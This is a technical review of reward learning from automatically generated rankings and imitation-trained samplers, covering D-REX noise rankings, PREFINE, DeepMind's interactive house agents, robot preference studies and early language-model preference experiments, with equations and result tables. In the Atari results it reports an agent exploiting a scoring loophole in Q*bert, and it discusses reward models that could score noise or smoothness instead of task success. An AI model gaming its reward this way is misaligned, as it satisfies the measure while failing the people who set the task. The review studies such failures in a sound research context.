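The reward model does not receive the noise level, so it has to predict the ranking from features of the runs. If plates reach the sink more often in runs with less noise, it learns to reward plates in the sink. A policy that clears more plates than the demonstrator should then score even higher.

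Brown and colleagues proved that the new policy is certain to beat the demonstrator if the demonstrator's return falls short of the best policy's by more than the largest loss that errors in the reward model and in reinforcement learning can cause. This condition is easiest to meet with a weak demonstrator. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts 1% less than the one before, so that the highest possible return is 100. If the reward model is wrong by up to 0.01 per step, its errors can lower the new policy's return by up to 2 points. If it is wrong by up to 0.1 per step, they can lower it by up to 20.

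D-REX assumes that the clone is clearly better than random behaviour and that adding noise makes it worse. If the clone picks the best action with probability β and there are many actions to choose from, the noisy version errs at a rate of about 1−β(1−ε). For β = 0.9, the rate rises from 10% without noise to 55% at ε = 0.5. This calculation counts mistakes but doesn't measure how much they reduce performance. For that, Brown and colleagues rely on Ross and Bagnell's bound on compounding error, which loosens as noise increases, but a looser bound only allows for worse performance and does not prove it.

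The better evidence is that in all nine tasks Brown and colleagues tested, average performance fell almost steadily as noise increased. The exception was at zero noise, where the clone often got stuck in most of the Atari games, for instance by never releasing a new ball in Breakout, so the researchers set the lowest noise level at 2%.

### The half-space argument

If the reward is linear in features with weights θ, a correct label on a pair of trajectories means that

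$$\theta\cdot\big(\phi(\tau^+)-\phi(\tau^-)\big)>0$$

This condition splits the space of possible weights along a flat boundary and keeps one side, which is called a half-space. Brown and colleagues consider comparisons drawn at random from all possible pairs of trajectories, each with a correct label. In their derivation, every comparison removes half of the wrong weights that remain, so *k* comparisons remove all but 2^(−*k*) of them. Removing a share *x* of the wrong weights takes

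$$k=\log_2\frac{1}{1-x}$$

comparisons, which comes to seven for 99% and ten for 99.9%.

The halving assumes that all wrong weights are equally easy to rule out, but weights close to the true ones are consistent with most comparisons. With two features and comparisons in uniformly random directions, the average share of weights left after *k* comparisons is 1/(*k*+1), so removing 99% takes 99 comparisons instead of seven. That would still be few for a program that can generate thousands of labels.

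Every label in D-REX favours behaviour closer to the clone over behaviour closer to random. Suppose the clone averages 6 units of progress and 0.5 of damage, while random actions average 0 and 3. If each noise level mixes these averages, the average difference between any two levels is a multiple of (6, −2.5). Thousands of pairs then impose the same condition on the reward weights. Even the absurd weights (1, 1), under which damage is as desirable as progress, satisfy this condition.

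A fit that favours small weights would give weights proportional to (6, −2.5), so a unit of damage would count 0.42 times as much as a unit of progress. These weights reflect how strongly noise affects each feature, which may have little to do with how much people care about it.

Adding noise gives more information about the weights when features deteriorate at different rates. If 10% noise raises damage to 2 but lowers progress only to 5.5, comparing this level with the clean clone rules out the weights (1, 1). Single runs also vary by chance, which creates more directions but makes some labels wrong. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample truly random constraints in practice and present noise as a heuristic substitute.

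### Results in nine tasks

The researchers took their demonstrations from partly trained reinforcement learning agents. They used one 1,000-step demonstration for each of two robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper, and ten demonstrations for each of seven Atari games. They ran the clone 100 times per task, with 5 runs at each of 20 noise levels for the robots and 20 runs at each of 5 levels for Atari.

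In the robot tasks, they discarded pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, which excludes 85 of the 190 combinations of levels. In Atari, they took 40,000 pairs of clips from the runs and required the less noisy clip to start no earlier in the game than the noisier one. They also added four runs in which the agent did nothing and ranked these last, because otherwise some agents stayed at the start screen collecting small rewards. The Atari labels therefore also contain some human knowledge about games: later clips are usually better, and doing nothing is bad.

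This table compares the trained agents with the demonstrations, the clone and, for Atari, an agent that received one point for every step it survived:

| Task | Best demonstration | Clone | D-REX | One point per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | −116 | 973 | – |
| Beamrider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 | 0 |
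| Pong | 14 | 9 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 426 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, by 77% in Hopper and 418% in HalfCheetah. It failed in Pong, where it did worse than the clone, and the paper doesn't explain why. In Q\*bert, the agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

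These figures are the best of three training runs, which the researchers selected using the true reward. Developers without access to the true reward could not select runs this way. Performance also varied widely in Hopper, with a standard deviation of 1,574.

Staying alive accounts for part of the gain. In Beamrider, Breakout and Q\*bert, the agent rewarded only for survival also beat the best demonstration. In Enduro and Seaquest it learned nothing useful, because a player can prolong those games indefinitely by doing nothing. The D-REX agent must therefore have learned something more specific from the noise rankings in those two games.

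D-REX used only the clone's trajectories in training the new agent, whereas Ibarz and colleagues also used a clone as the starting policy in their Atari experiments. D-REX shows that a clone's runs can be enough to learn a useful reward, even when the clone performs as badly as the one in HalfCheetah. The study did not test the method with runs from another sampler.

### Uneven effects of noise

A random action can be harmless or disastrous depending on when it happens. Suppose a run fails only if a random action falls on one of three critical moments. A run with 10% noise then succeeds 73% of the time, and one with 20% noise succeeds 51% of the time. When only one of the two succeeds, the automatic label is wrong in 28% of cases because the noisier run is the one that succeeded. Comparing 10% with 50% noise cuts this error rate to 5%, which is a good reason to discard pairs with similar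 noise levels.

Most of the drop in performance may also occur within a narrow range of noise levels. If performance falls from 73 points to 12 between 20% and 50% noise, but only from 5 to almost 0 between 60% and 90%, D-REX still gives both pairs the same label. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) introduced SSRR, which accounts for the size of the drop. SSRR replaces the clone with a policy from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a policy together with a reward that distinguishes the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations. It uses that reward to estimate performance at each noise level and fits an S-shaped curve to the estimates. It then trains a new reward model to give each run the value on the curve at its noise level.

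Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Aux-AIRL*, found that the shape of the noise curve hardly mattered. In Hopper, where the demonstrations scored about 1,130, a straight line gave an average return of 2,447 and the S-shaped curve gave 1,917. In HalfCheetah, curves chosen by hand worked at least as well as fitted ones. But when they dropped the noise curve and trained the new reward model directly on AIRL's reward, the agents no longer beat the demonstrations. The researchers suggest that both SSRR and D-REX work because of the rule "noisier is worse".

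Their results also show that these methods are unstable. Three HalfCheetah runs with the S-shaped curve ended with returns of 1,727, 2,419 and −699, although the correlation between the learned and true rewards was between 0.95 and 0.97 in all three. Cui and colleagues add that both of their tasks reward running faster, which makes it easy to extrapolate from bad to good behaviour.

*Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2023) keeps the noisy clones of D-REX but assumes that the difference in return between two runs is proportional to the distance between the policies that produced them. It reports a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward and a 95% improvement in policy performance in HalfCheetah over earlier methods. The assumption is more plausible for two noisy versions of one clone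 than for policies in general, since two very different ways of clearing a table can be equally good.

### Clumsiness and deliberate mistakes

Noise makes a robot clumsy, but a trained policy usually makes different mistakes. For example, it might stack plates too high. Random movements would almost never build a tall stack, so ranking trajectories by noise doesn't train the reward model to penalise one.

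*Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021) makes a similar objection, that noisy runs may not represent the full range of bad behaviour. It instead produces worse policies by training on fewer demonstrations, using a smaller network or forcing more of the network's connections to zero. A robot trained on three demonstrations instead of thirty might confidently reach for the wrong plate, which is closer to the mistakes of a real policy. This requires training a separate policy for each level of quality, whereas D-REX needs only one clone. The weaker policies also still may not show mistakes that appear only under reinforcement learning.

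Blending a good trajectory with a bad one is another way to rank behaviour without an annotator. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (2022) averages the two step by step in different proportions and ranks the blends by the share of the better trajectory. The ranking is correct if the reward is linear in the averaged features, but for many tasks the reward is not linear. For example, if one path goes to the left of a glass and the other to the right, a path halfway between them knocks the glass over.

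### Rewards that detect noise

A reward model could also fit the rankings by detecting the noise itself. Jerky movements are more common in noisy runs, so a model that only penalises jerkiness would order most pairs correctly without learning anything about plates. It would then score a robot that moves smoothly past the table higher than one that clears the table jerkily.

Brown and colleagues partly answer this concern. They tested their reward models on trajectories from agents that had trained for longer than the demonstrator, and found fairly strong correlations between predicted and true returns in most tasks. In Seaquest, the model penalised an imminent collision with an enemy. Agents trained on the reward models also beat the demonstrations by wide margins, which would be unlikely if the models had only detected randomness. The risk is greater in tasks where smooth movement is a poor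 sign of success. A useful test would be to check whether the model ranks a jerky run that succeeds above a smooth one that fails.

In some tasks, smoothness is part of what people want. *Explore 3D Dance Generation via Reward Model from Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2023) applies the D-REX ranking to computer-generated dance, starting from a policy cloned from human dancers. Random movements surely make a dance worse, but ranking by noise provides little information about which of two competent dances people would prefer.

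### Noisy clones in a learned simulation

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* runs the noisy clone in a learned simulation, which avoids the risk of a deliberately clumsy robot breaking things. The researchers ranked the simulated runs by the amount of noise and placed every demonstration above all of them. They used these labels only to prepare the reward model, then improved it with comparisons from a simulated annotator that made no mistakes and skipped pairs that were too close.

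In a simple maze, with 60 comparisons, an agent without demonstrations never reached the goal after 18 training runs, succeeded 56% of the time after 24, and always succeeded after 30. With two demonstrations and the automatic labels, it always succeeded after 18. In a harder version, where the agent saw only images of the maze and the annotator provided 1,000 comparisons, ten demonstrations raised the success rate from 25% to 69%. Each rate comes from 16 test runs.

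The agent chose its actions by planning with the reward model and did not start from the clone's weights, so the demonstrations could help only through the labels. This separates the effect of the labels from that of the starting policy more cleanly than the Atari experiments did. It does not isolate the effect of the noise, because the reward model also learned from labels that ranked demonstrations above the clone. The researchers did not test the method with human annotators.

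### Ranking chosen behaviour above a policy's own

Developers can also create pairs by ranking an expert's behaviour above the policy's own, as Ibarz and colleagues did in Atari games. In *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design*, the user chose between short clips of what four simple policies would do next in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. All the clips began in the same situation, so differences in starting position could not distort the comparison.

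Eight such demonstrations took about 15 minutes and produced a policy that landed successfully in over 90% of episodes in all three training runs. Preparing the four simple policies had taken about an hour. With the same 15 minutes of labelling, ordinary preference learning on random clips from training succeeded in one of three runs. In the other two, the spacecraft learned to hover, so the user never saw a landing and could not express a preference for one.

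The researchers found that cloning made preference learning worse, but they gave no figures. Their clones were poor, so imitation may have pulled the policy towards bad behaviour. They suggested using cloning only to provide a starting policy, instead of combining the cloning and preference objectives.

For language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, a program can pair the trajectories. *Trial and Error* (2024) trains an agent by cloning expert trajectories, lets it attempt the tasks, and pairs each failure with the expert's trajectory for the same task. It then trains the agent on these pairs with DPO and repeats the process with the agent's new failures. Because both trajectories are for the same task and one is known to have failed, the label is usually reliable if the expert succeeded. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) points out that some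 methods go further and treat every expert step as correct, which does not work when the expert often fails.

### PREFINE: pairing recorded actions with a policy's own

Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026), in *PREFINE*, used such pairs to make an existing policy safer. They first cloned high-reward recordings regardless of safety, then selected 100 safe recordings and 20 unsafe ones. At every step of a recording, the policy in training proposes its own action. A program labels the recorded action as better if the recording is safe, and the policy's action as better if the recording is unsafe.

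Verma and colleagues call the result a counterfactual trajectory, but it keeps the recorded situations and changes only the actions. The policy's own actions would have led it elsewhere, so the pairs do not show the consequences of its choices. For a recorded safe action *a*⁺ and the policy's alternative *a*⁻ in situation *s*, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}\right]\right)-\lambda\log\pi(a^+\mid s)$$

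The first part is the DPO loss, with the original clone as π_ref. The second is ordinary behaviour cloning on the safe recordings, weighted by λ. Steps from unsafe recordings use only the first part.

Many of the automatic labels may be wrong, because the policy's alternative to a safe action can be just as safe. Verma and colleagues report that the rate of false labels fell during training from about 70% to 62% in HalfCheetah and from 54% to 38% in Walker, another simulated runner. These numbers are hard to interpret because the paper counts a mismatch when one action in a pair is safe and the other unsafe, which is what a correct label requires. Also, if 62% of the labels were wrong, the preference loss should have tended to make the policy less safe, but the policy became safer.

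Across 12 simulated tasks, average cost, which measures unsafe behaviour, fell from 5.65 to 0.36, where anything below 1 counts as safe. Only one task stayed above 1. Average reward also fell, from 0.87 to 0.65, although the paper describes the original performance as maintained. Simply cloning the safe recordings did worse on both measures, with a reward of 0.57 and a cost of 2.14.

Cloning was essential here, unlike in the Lunar Lander study. When Verma and colleagues removed the cloning term, costs fell further but reward dropped sharply within the first 10,000 training steps. The recordings that PREFINE imitates are both safe and successful, so imitation and preferences mostly push the policy toward the same behaviour.

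### When automatic labels can replace an annotator

Noise rankings are good enough when random actions reliably damage what people care about and developers need only a rough reward. Developers can check whether the rankings match people's preferences by asking people to label a small sample of the same pairs. If people's labels match the noise ranking on 45 of 50 pairs, the true rate of agreement is probably within about 8 percentage points of 90%. The sample should also include pairs of runs with no added noise, since the reward model will later score a policy that takes no random actions.

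Ranking an expert above the policy is safest when both start from the same situation and a program can verify, for example by running software tests, that the expert succeeded and the policy failed. Without such a check, the labels become less reliable as the policy improves and eventually penalise it for finding a better method than the expert's. Developers should then reduce the weight of these labels or stop adding them.

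Labels based on the amount of noise or the identity of the expert cannot settle a trade-off that the demonstrations leave open. If one robot clears the table in five minutes and chips a plate, while another takes ten minutes and chips nothing, someone has to ask the owner which result they prefer.

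## Interactive agents and robots trained first by imitation

Many everyday requests are too vague for a program to judge whether an agent has carried them out well. If someone asks a household robot to put a cup down nearby, several places would do, and the best one depends on where the person is sitting. Developers then need people to judge the behaviour, which has to be good enough to be worth judging. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team used an agent trained by behaviour cloning to produce such behaviour. Robot researchers have since applied similar procedures to physical arms, where every run takes time and can break something.

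### A cloned agent in a simulated house

The team worked in a simulated house with randomly arranged rooms, furniture and toys. In each five-minute episode, one player (the setter) gave instructions or asked questions, and another (the solver) responded. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* describes how the team recorded people in both roles and cloned the solver's behaviour from 275,676 episodes, almost three years of play. People then set tasks for the clone, which took over as solver.

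Raters later watched recordings from the solver's viewpoint and marked moments of progress or regression. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on a bedroom shelf, picking up the duck or entering the bedroom counted as progress, while picking up another object counted as regression. Raters made 14 marks per episode on average, and most episodes had a single rater. The team collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 30,000 hours of recordings.

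People produced some of this behaviour. Raters also marked episodes between two people, which mostly showed long stretches of good behaviour. In other episodes, a second person watched the agent, took control when it failed, completed the task and handed control back. These recordings show the clone's mistakes next to their corrections. The total of 364,690 includes both kinds of episode, so the results do not show how well a reward model would have worked if trained on the clone's behaviour alone.

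### Comparing moments within one episode

The team judged it impractical to compare two separate episodes, because any two in the house have different rooms, conversations and tasks. A rater has no sensible way to choose between an agent stacking fruit and one answering a question about a rocket. Starting both episodes from the same situation would help only briefly, since long interactions soon diverge.

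The team instead treated each mark as a comparison between an earlier and a later moment of the same episode. A positive mark means that the rater prefers the later moment, and a negative mark means the opposite. Let *U*(*t*) be the reward model's score for everything seen and said up to time *t*. For two moments *t*₁ < *t*₂, the loss is

$$\ell(t_1,t_2)=\begin{cases}-\log\sigma\big(U(t_2)-U(t_1)\big) & \text{if all marks in between are positive}\\[2pt] -\log\sigma\big(U(t_1)-U(t_2)\big) & \text{if all marks in between are negative}\\[2pt] C\,\big(U(t_2)-U(t_1)\big)^2 & \text{if there are no marks in between}\end{cases}$$

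The first two lines are the Bradley–Terry loss. The third line, weighted by a constant *C*, keeps the score steady while nothing important happens. Training skips pairs of moments that have both positive and negative marks between them.

Suppose a setter asks for a roll of tissue in the bathtub. The score is 0.5 before the agent picks up the roll and 1.5 afterwards, so a positive mark in between adds −ln σ(1) ≈ 0.31 to the loss. If the agent then drops the roll on the floor and the score stays at 1.5, a negative mark for the drop adds −ln σ(0) ≈ 0.69, and training lowers the score for the moments after the drop.

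One episode provides many such pairs. Fourteen positive marks divide it into 15 stretches, which form 105 pairs, although these all rest on the same 14 judgements. The layout of the house is the same at both moments, so it cancels out of the comparison. This helps, because the layout has nothing to do with how well the agent performed.

The team acknowledges two weaknesses in the method. Every mark counts equally, so a trivial error can lower the score as much as a serious one. Raters may also mark a necessary setback as regression. For example, if the agent has to take apart a small tower to build a larger one, a model trained on such marks could make it less likely to start.

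### Results in the simulated house

In this project, the clone produced much of the behaviour that raters judged, and its weights were the starting point for both the reward model and the improved agent. During reinforcement learning, the agent also kept imitating recordings of people.

The reward model was also trained on artificial failures. For about a third of the episodes, a program swapped in an instruction or utterance from another episode, which almost always made the solver's behaviour wrong. These examples add contrast between success and failure without relying on the clone to produce it.

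For reinforcement learning, the simulator recreated the start of a recorded episode and replayed the human setter's actions while the agent acted freely. The agent's reward at each step was the change in score, *U*(*t*+1) − *U*(*t*). An agent therefore gains no net reward by repeatedly dropping an object and picking it up again, provided the model lowers the score after each drop. The replayed setter could not react to the agent, so a question such as which ball to fetch would get no useful answer.

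The trained agent succeeded in 89% of live interactions with people. This was 93% of the rate for human solvers, which implies a human rate of about 96%. In the team's 2021 evaluation, the clone had succeeded just over 70% of the time, or 75% of the human rate. The trained agent also did significantly better than a clone in a direct comparison in the 2022 study.

More cloning would probably not have produced the same gain. On the task of putting one object next to another, the clone stopped improving after about 700,000 training updates, and reinforcement learning then roughly doubled its success rate. The improved agent also beat a clone with more than twice as many parameters. Agents trained on programmed rewards for six simple tasks did well on those tasks but poorly on requests from people. The gains from human judgements were larger for movement than for answering questions.

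### Building towers in two rounds

The team also tested whether a second round of judgements would help, using only requests to build towers. People first collected 55,000 episodes with the clone. Raters marked these, and the team trained a reward model and an improved agent. People then collected another 66,000 episodes with the improved agent, and the team trained a second reward model on both sets.

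According to DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022), the behaviour-cloned agent built the requested tower 28% of the time. The later agent succeeded 57% of the time after the first round and 72% after the second, compared with 61% for human players.

This test comes closer to isolating the sampler's effect than the Atari experiments do. Both agents started from the clone's weights, so the second did not benefit from a better initial policy. But the second reward model learned from 121,000 episodes instead of 55,000, and the team did not train a comparison agent on that many episodes from the clone alone. The rise from 57% to 72% could therefore come from a better sampler, more data or both.

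The team had reason to expect that the source of the data would matter, because people judge only the behaviour they see. The team calls a reward model "local", meaning that its scores are useful only near the current policy, so developers must collect more data as training changes that policy. The clone fails at 72% of its towers, so its recordings presumably contain many early mistakes but few nearly finished towers. A better agent reaches the last blocks more often, so raters can show which ways of placing them make the tower fall.

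The study did not measure how quickly the reward model's accuracy declines as the policy changes. In the main experiment, a single round of reinforcement learning greatly improved the agent without any labels on the new agent's behaviour. Continued imitation of human players may have helped by keeping the agent close to behaviour that raters had seen. The tower result fits the theoretical argument for updating the sampler, which is strongest when the clone starts far from the target.

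### Three approaches to robot preferences

Many robot developers now start from a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. They fine-tune it on demonstrations, then use preferences to improve the resulting clone.

Three recent studies obtain the preferences in different ways. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare videos of two runs on several criteria. In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) based the labels on an operator's decisions to take control. In *STARE-VLA*, Xu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used a program to compare simulated runs by their rewards.

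| | Torne and colleagues | Xia and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of behaviour | Demonstrations, then runs of the improving policy | The clone's runs with human corrections, plus demonstrations | In one of two benchmarks, runs of a different robot policy |
| Labels | People's choices on each criterion | Actions just before a takeover count as bad | Program compares rewards |
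| Amount | 1,109 pairs over four real tasks | 50 runs per simulated task, 20 per real task | 50 pairs per task |
| New runs between rounds of labelling | Yes | In one test, every 20 runs | No |
| What the study compares | Label formats and training methods | Training methods, one of which uses artificial failures | Training methods |

None of the three keeps the training method and the number of labels fixed while changing only the sampler.

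### Several judgements on each pair of runs

Torne and colleagues collected a separate preference for each criterion, because people may disagree about which of two robot runs is better overall. If one robot serves toast with its gripper fingers and another uses a spatula but drops the toast, people can easily say which run was cleaner and which got the toast onto the plate. In the toast task, annotators chose the criteria themselves. They used 41 labels, such as "cleanliness" and "jerky motion", and made nearly 1,500 judgements on 295 pairs.

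A single reward model receives the name of a criterion along with a run and gives a score for that criterion, *r*(τ | *l*). The researchers fit it with the Bradley–Terry loss, added up over the criteria. They then train the policy to predict the actions in all the stored runs, but also tell it how each run scored:

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{\tau}\sum_{t}\log\pi\big(a_t \mid s_t,\; r(\tau\mid l_1),\dots,r(\tau\mid l_K)\big)$$

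This is the behaviour cloning objective with scores added. The policy learns how a fast run differs from a slow one, and at test time the developers ask it for high scores. Poor runs are still useful as examples of low scores. The policy doesn't search for new behaviour that the reward model happens to rate highly, so this method should be less prone to the reward exploitation seen in Atari.

The real tasks were setting a table, plating toast, folding shorts and putting a cube into a chosen bowl. Across all four, the researchers used 386 demonstrations and 928 runs of the policies. The paper describes every task as starting from demonstrations, but its data table lists none for the cube task. This table shows the success rates, with 20 test runs per method on each task:

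| Method | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Cloning with successful new runs added | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| One overall preference, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| One overall preference, more pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Separate criteria | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

Separate criteria produce several labels per pair. For the fourth row, annotators therefore compared enough additional pairs to match the total number of labels, except in the shorts task, where this would have cost too much. The extra pairs hardly helped. Adding successful runs to the cloning data raised the average by only six points, so new runs without detailed labels cannot explain most of the gain either.

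In the shorts task, annotators at first mostly judged whether each fold happened at all. As the policy improved and folding became reliable, more of their judgements concerned wrinkles and the final alignment. A dataset made only from the first policy's runs would have contained little information about wrinkles, because few of those runs produced shorts folded well enough to compare.

Separate criteria also allowed a policy to combine behaviours that never appeared together in a recording. In a simulated task, a robot had to place a nut on the right one of two pegs. The recordings included fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. After training with preferences for speed and for the choice of peg, the policy placed the nut on the right peg in about 253 time steps, compared with 348 for the clone. The sampler had produced fast placements and right-peg placements,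 but no fast placements on the right peg. Similarly, in the linear example of Zhu and colleagues, labels on wiping carried over to a robot carrying single plates.

### Labels from human takeovers

Xia and colleagues trained a policy by cloning expert demonstrations, then had an operator watch it control a robot. When the robot was about to fail, the operator took control and completed the task. A program then marked the ten actions before each takeover as undesirable and all other actions, including the operator's corrections, as desirable.

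This approach does not require two runs from the same situation, which the researchers consider hard to obtain because a robot's actions often cannot be undone. For an action *a* in situation *s*, let *r* be log(π(*a*|*s*)/π_ref(*a*|*s*)), which measures how much more probable training has made the action. Training then maximises

$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(r-z_0) & \text{if the action is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(z_0-r) & \text{if it is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

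where *z*₀ is the KL divergence between the new policy and the clone. Each action is thus judged against the policy's overall change instead of against a matched alternative. The weights λ_D and λ_U put more emphasis on good actions that the policy predicts badly and on bad actions that it still comes close to repeating.

The ten-action rule is crude. In the real peg-insertion task, the demonstrations ran at 20 actions per second, so at that rate ten actions cover only half a second. If the robot grips a part badly and the operator intervenes three seconds later, the program marks the bad grip as desirable.

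The average success rate over four simulated tasks rose from 40.5% to 48%. In the real task of fitting a square part onto a peg, it rose from 65% (13 of 20 trials) to 85% (17 of 20). A difference of four trials could easily arise by chance, but success rates also rose in two other real tasks and when the researchers moved the peg, changed its colour or replaced the tablecloth.

Cloning the operator's corrections along with the demonstrations, as DAgger does, gave 39% in simulation, slightly worse than the original clone. Learning which actions to avoid therefore seems to have mattered in these experiments.

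Two of the baselines allow a rough comparison of samplers. One used DPO on pairs in which the worse action was the clone's own with random noise added, and it scored 37%. Xia and colleagues attribute the low score to the lack of real errors, which fits the earlier concern that noise makes a robot clumsy without reproducing its typical mistakes. A simpler method that also learned from individual good and bad actions, but took its failures from real takeovers, scored 43.5%. The two baselines also differ in their training objectives, so the 6.5-point gap does not measure the value of real errors alone.

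In a longer test, the researchers updated the policy after every 20 runs. Its success rate kept rising and the operator had to intervene less often, so each new batch contained fewer corrections to learn from.

### Pairs from a different policy

Xu and colleagues trained on preferences after cloning and before reinforcement learning. They worked only in simulation, on the SimplerEnv and ManiSkill3 benchmarks. For SimplerEnv, they sampled the runs from Octo, another general-purpose robot policy, rather than from the clone they were training. Octo succeeded in at most 30% of the SimplerEnv trials on average, so it provided plenty of failures, but these may differ from the clone's.

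Their method divides a run into stages, such as reaching, grasping, transporting and placing. It compares two runs at a given stage only if the earlier stages succeeded, so a robot that grasps a cube well but misses the target still gets credit for the grasp. With ℓ for the cost of a stage, such as the average distance to the object while reaching, the loss for one stage is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\,q^+-q^-+\lambda(\ell^--\ell^+)\,\big]\Big)$$

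where *q* is the average change in the log-probability of the run's actions since cloning. The costs do not depend on the policy in training, so they affect only how strongly each pair counts. Xu and colleagues intend the costs to focus training on the stages where the two runs differ most, but the formula does the opposite when the preferred run has the lower cost. If the cost term raises the expression inside σ from 0 to 1, the strength of the update falls from 0.5 to 0.27.

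The comparisons helped only modestly. These are the average success rates with OpenVLA, one of the two VLA models tested:

| Training | SimplerEnv | ManiSkill3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 41.7% | 15.0% |
| Cloning, then whole-run preferences | 43.9% | 18.0% |
| Cloning, then stage preferences | 51.6% | 20.8% |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning with stage rewards | 94.6% | 93.4% |
| All three steps | 98.0% | 96.4% |

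Reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement, using rewards from the simulator rather than from the preference pairs. The preference step before it added about three points on each benchmark. With the other model, π₀.₅, whole-run preferences lowered the success rate on the two benchmarks by 3.5 and 3 points. A mismatch between the sampled runs and the model's own behaviour could be one cause, but the study did not repeat the training with pairs from the clone.

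### Resets, damage and scarce failures

A simulator can restart instantly, and Xu and colleagues ran 100 copies of SimplerEnv in parallel. After a run on a real robot, someone may have to refold the shorts or put the dishes back. This helps explain why the robot studies use tens or hundreds of runs per task, while the simulated house provided hundreds of thousands of episodes.

Resets are also imprecise. A language model can answer exactly the same prompt twice, but a robot's second attempt may start with a piece of toast at a different angle. An annotator may then prefer a run because it had an easier start, and the reward model may learn to score easier starts more highly. Randomising the starting positions should prevent these differences from consistently favouring one policy, but it adds noise to the labels.

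Tasks can also vary between comparisons. *RoboArena* (2025), a system for ranking robot policies through paired real-world tests, notes that the Bradley–Terry model assumes the same conditions in every comparison. It adds terms for the difficulty of each type of task, which can differ between policies. It can also help to have the reward model examine two videos together instead of scoring each one separately, as *Robometer* (2026), a general reward model for robots, does. On unfamiliar data, a measure of agreement between its rankings of runs and the correct order rose from 0.325 with the Bradley–Terry loss to 0.655.

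Failures are useful for comparison but can damage the robot or its surroundings. An operator who takes over prevents the damage, but the recording then shows only that the operator expected trouble, not whether the robot would have scratched a plate or smashed it.

As the clone improves, failures also become scarce. If it succeeds half the time, half of all random pairs contain one success and one failure. At a success rate of 90%, only 18% of pairs do, and at 98% only 4%. Collecting 50 failures would take about 500 runs at 90% and 2,500 at 98%. If each run and reset takes three minutes, that is 25 and 125 hours of robot time, respectively.

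Failed runs can come from human operators instead of a clone. For *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025), people steered a real robot arm by keyboard for 100 episodes and succeeded in about 60% of them. A vision-language model labelled the preferences, and the researchers trained a policy directly on the labels. This provided both good and bad runs without an imitation phase, but a trained policy may make different mistakes from a person at a keyboard.

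Developers can also learn from a clone that almost never fails by comparing its successful runs. Two robots may both set the table correctly, but one puts the plates down gently while the other drops them the last few centimetres. These runs get the same label if developers record only success, but developers can distinguish them by rating carefulness separately.

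## Language models compared under different sampling policies

Experiments with language models don't involve the resets and breakages that complicate robot experiments, so researchers can change the sampling policy while keeping more of the experiment fixed. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026, using reward models instead of human annotators.

### The fine-tuned model as a sampler

An SFT model is a cloned policy that has learned to predict the demonstrator's next token, which is a word or part of one. It draws each token at random, so it usually gives different answers when it receives the same prompt twice. Developers control the randomness with a setting called temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the model gives one token a probability of 60% and its only alternative 40%. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 raises the first token's probability to 64%, and lowering it to 0.1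 raises it to 98%. At 0.1, two answers will often be nearly identical, so comparing them will reveal little.

Once developers had an SFT model, it was the natural source of answers to compare. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic procedure, in which both answers in every pair come from the reference model, typically the SFT model.

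### Fixed and continuous collection in 2019

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of a fixed sampler in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that had learned to predict general web text but had not been cloned from demonstrations of the task. For two style tasks, they also trained it on books, but not on examples of the style they wanted. Labellers read four texts at a time and picked the best.

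In the offline version, all the texts came from this original model. In the online version, labellers kept receiving texts from the current policy, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times along the way. This table shows which of the two resulting policies people preferred:

| Task | Labels for each policy | Preferred online | Preferred offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a story positively | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
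| Continuing a story vividly | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summarising news articles | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% instead of 64% for Reddit posts. Either way, online collection seems to have helped with summaries but not with style. One reason may be that the original model already wrote some cheerful and vivid sentences, whereas only 6 of 30 summaries it wrote for each summarisation task were accurate.

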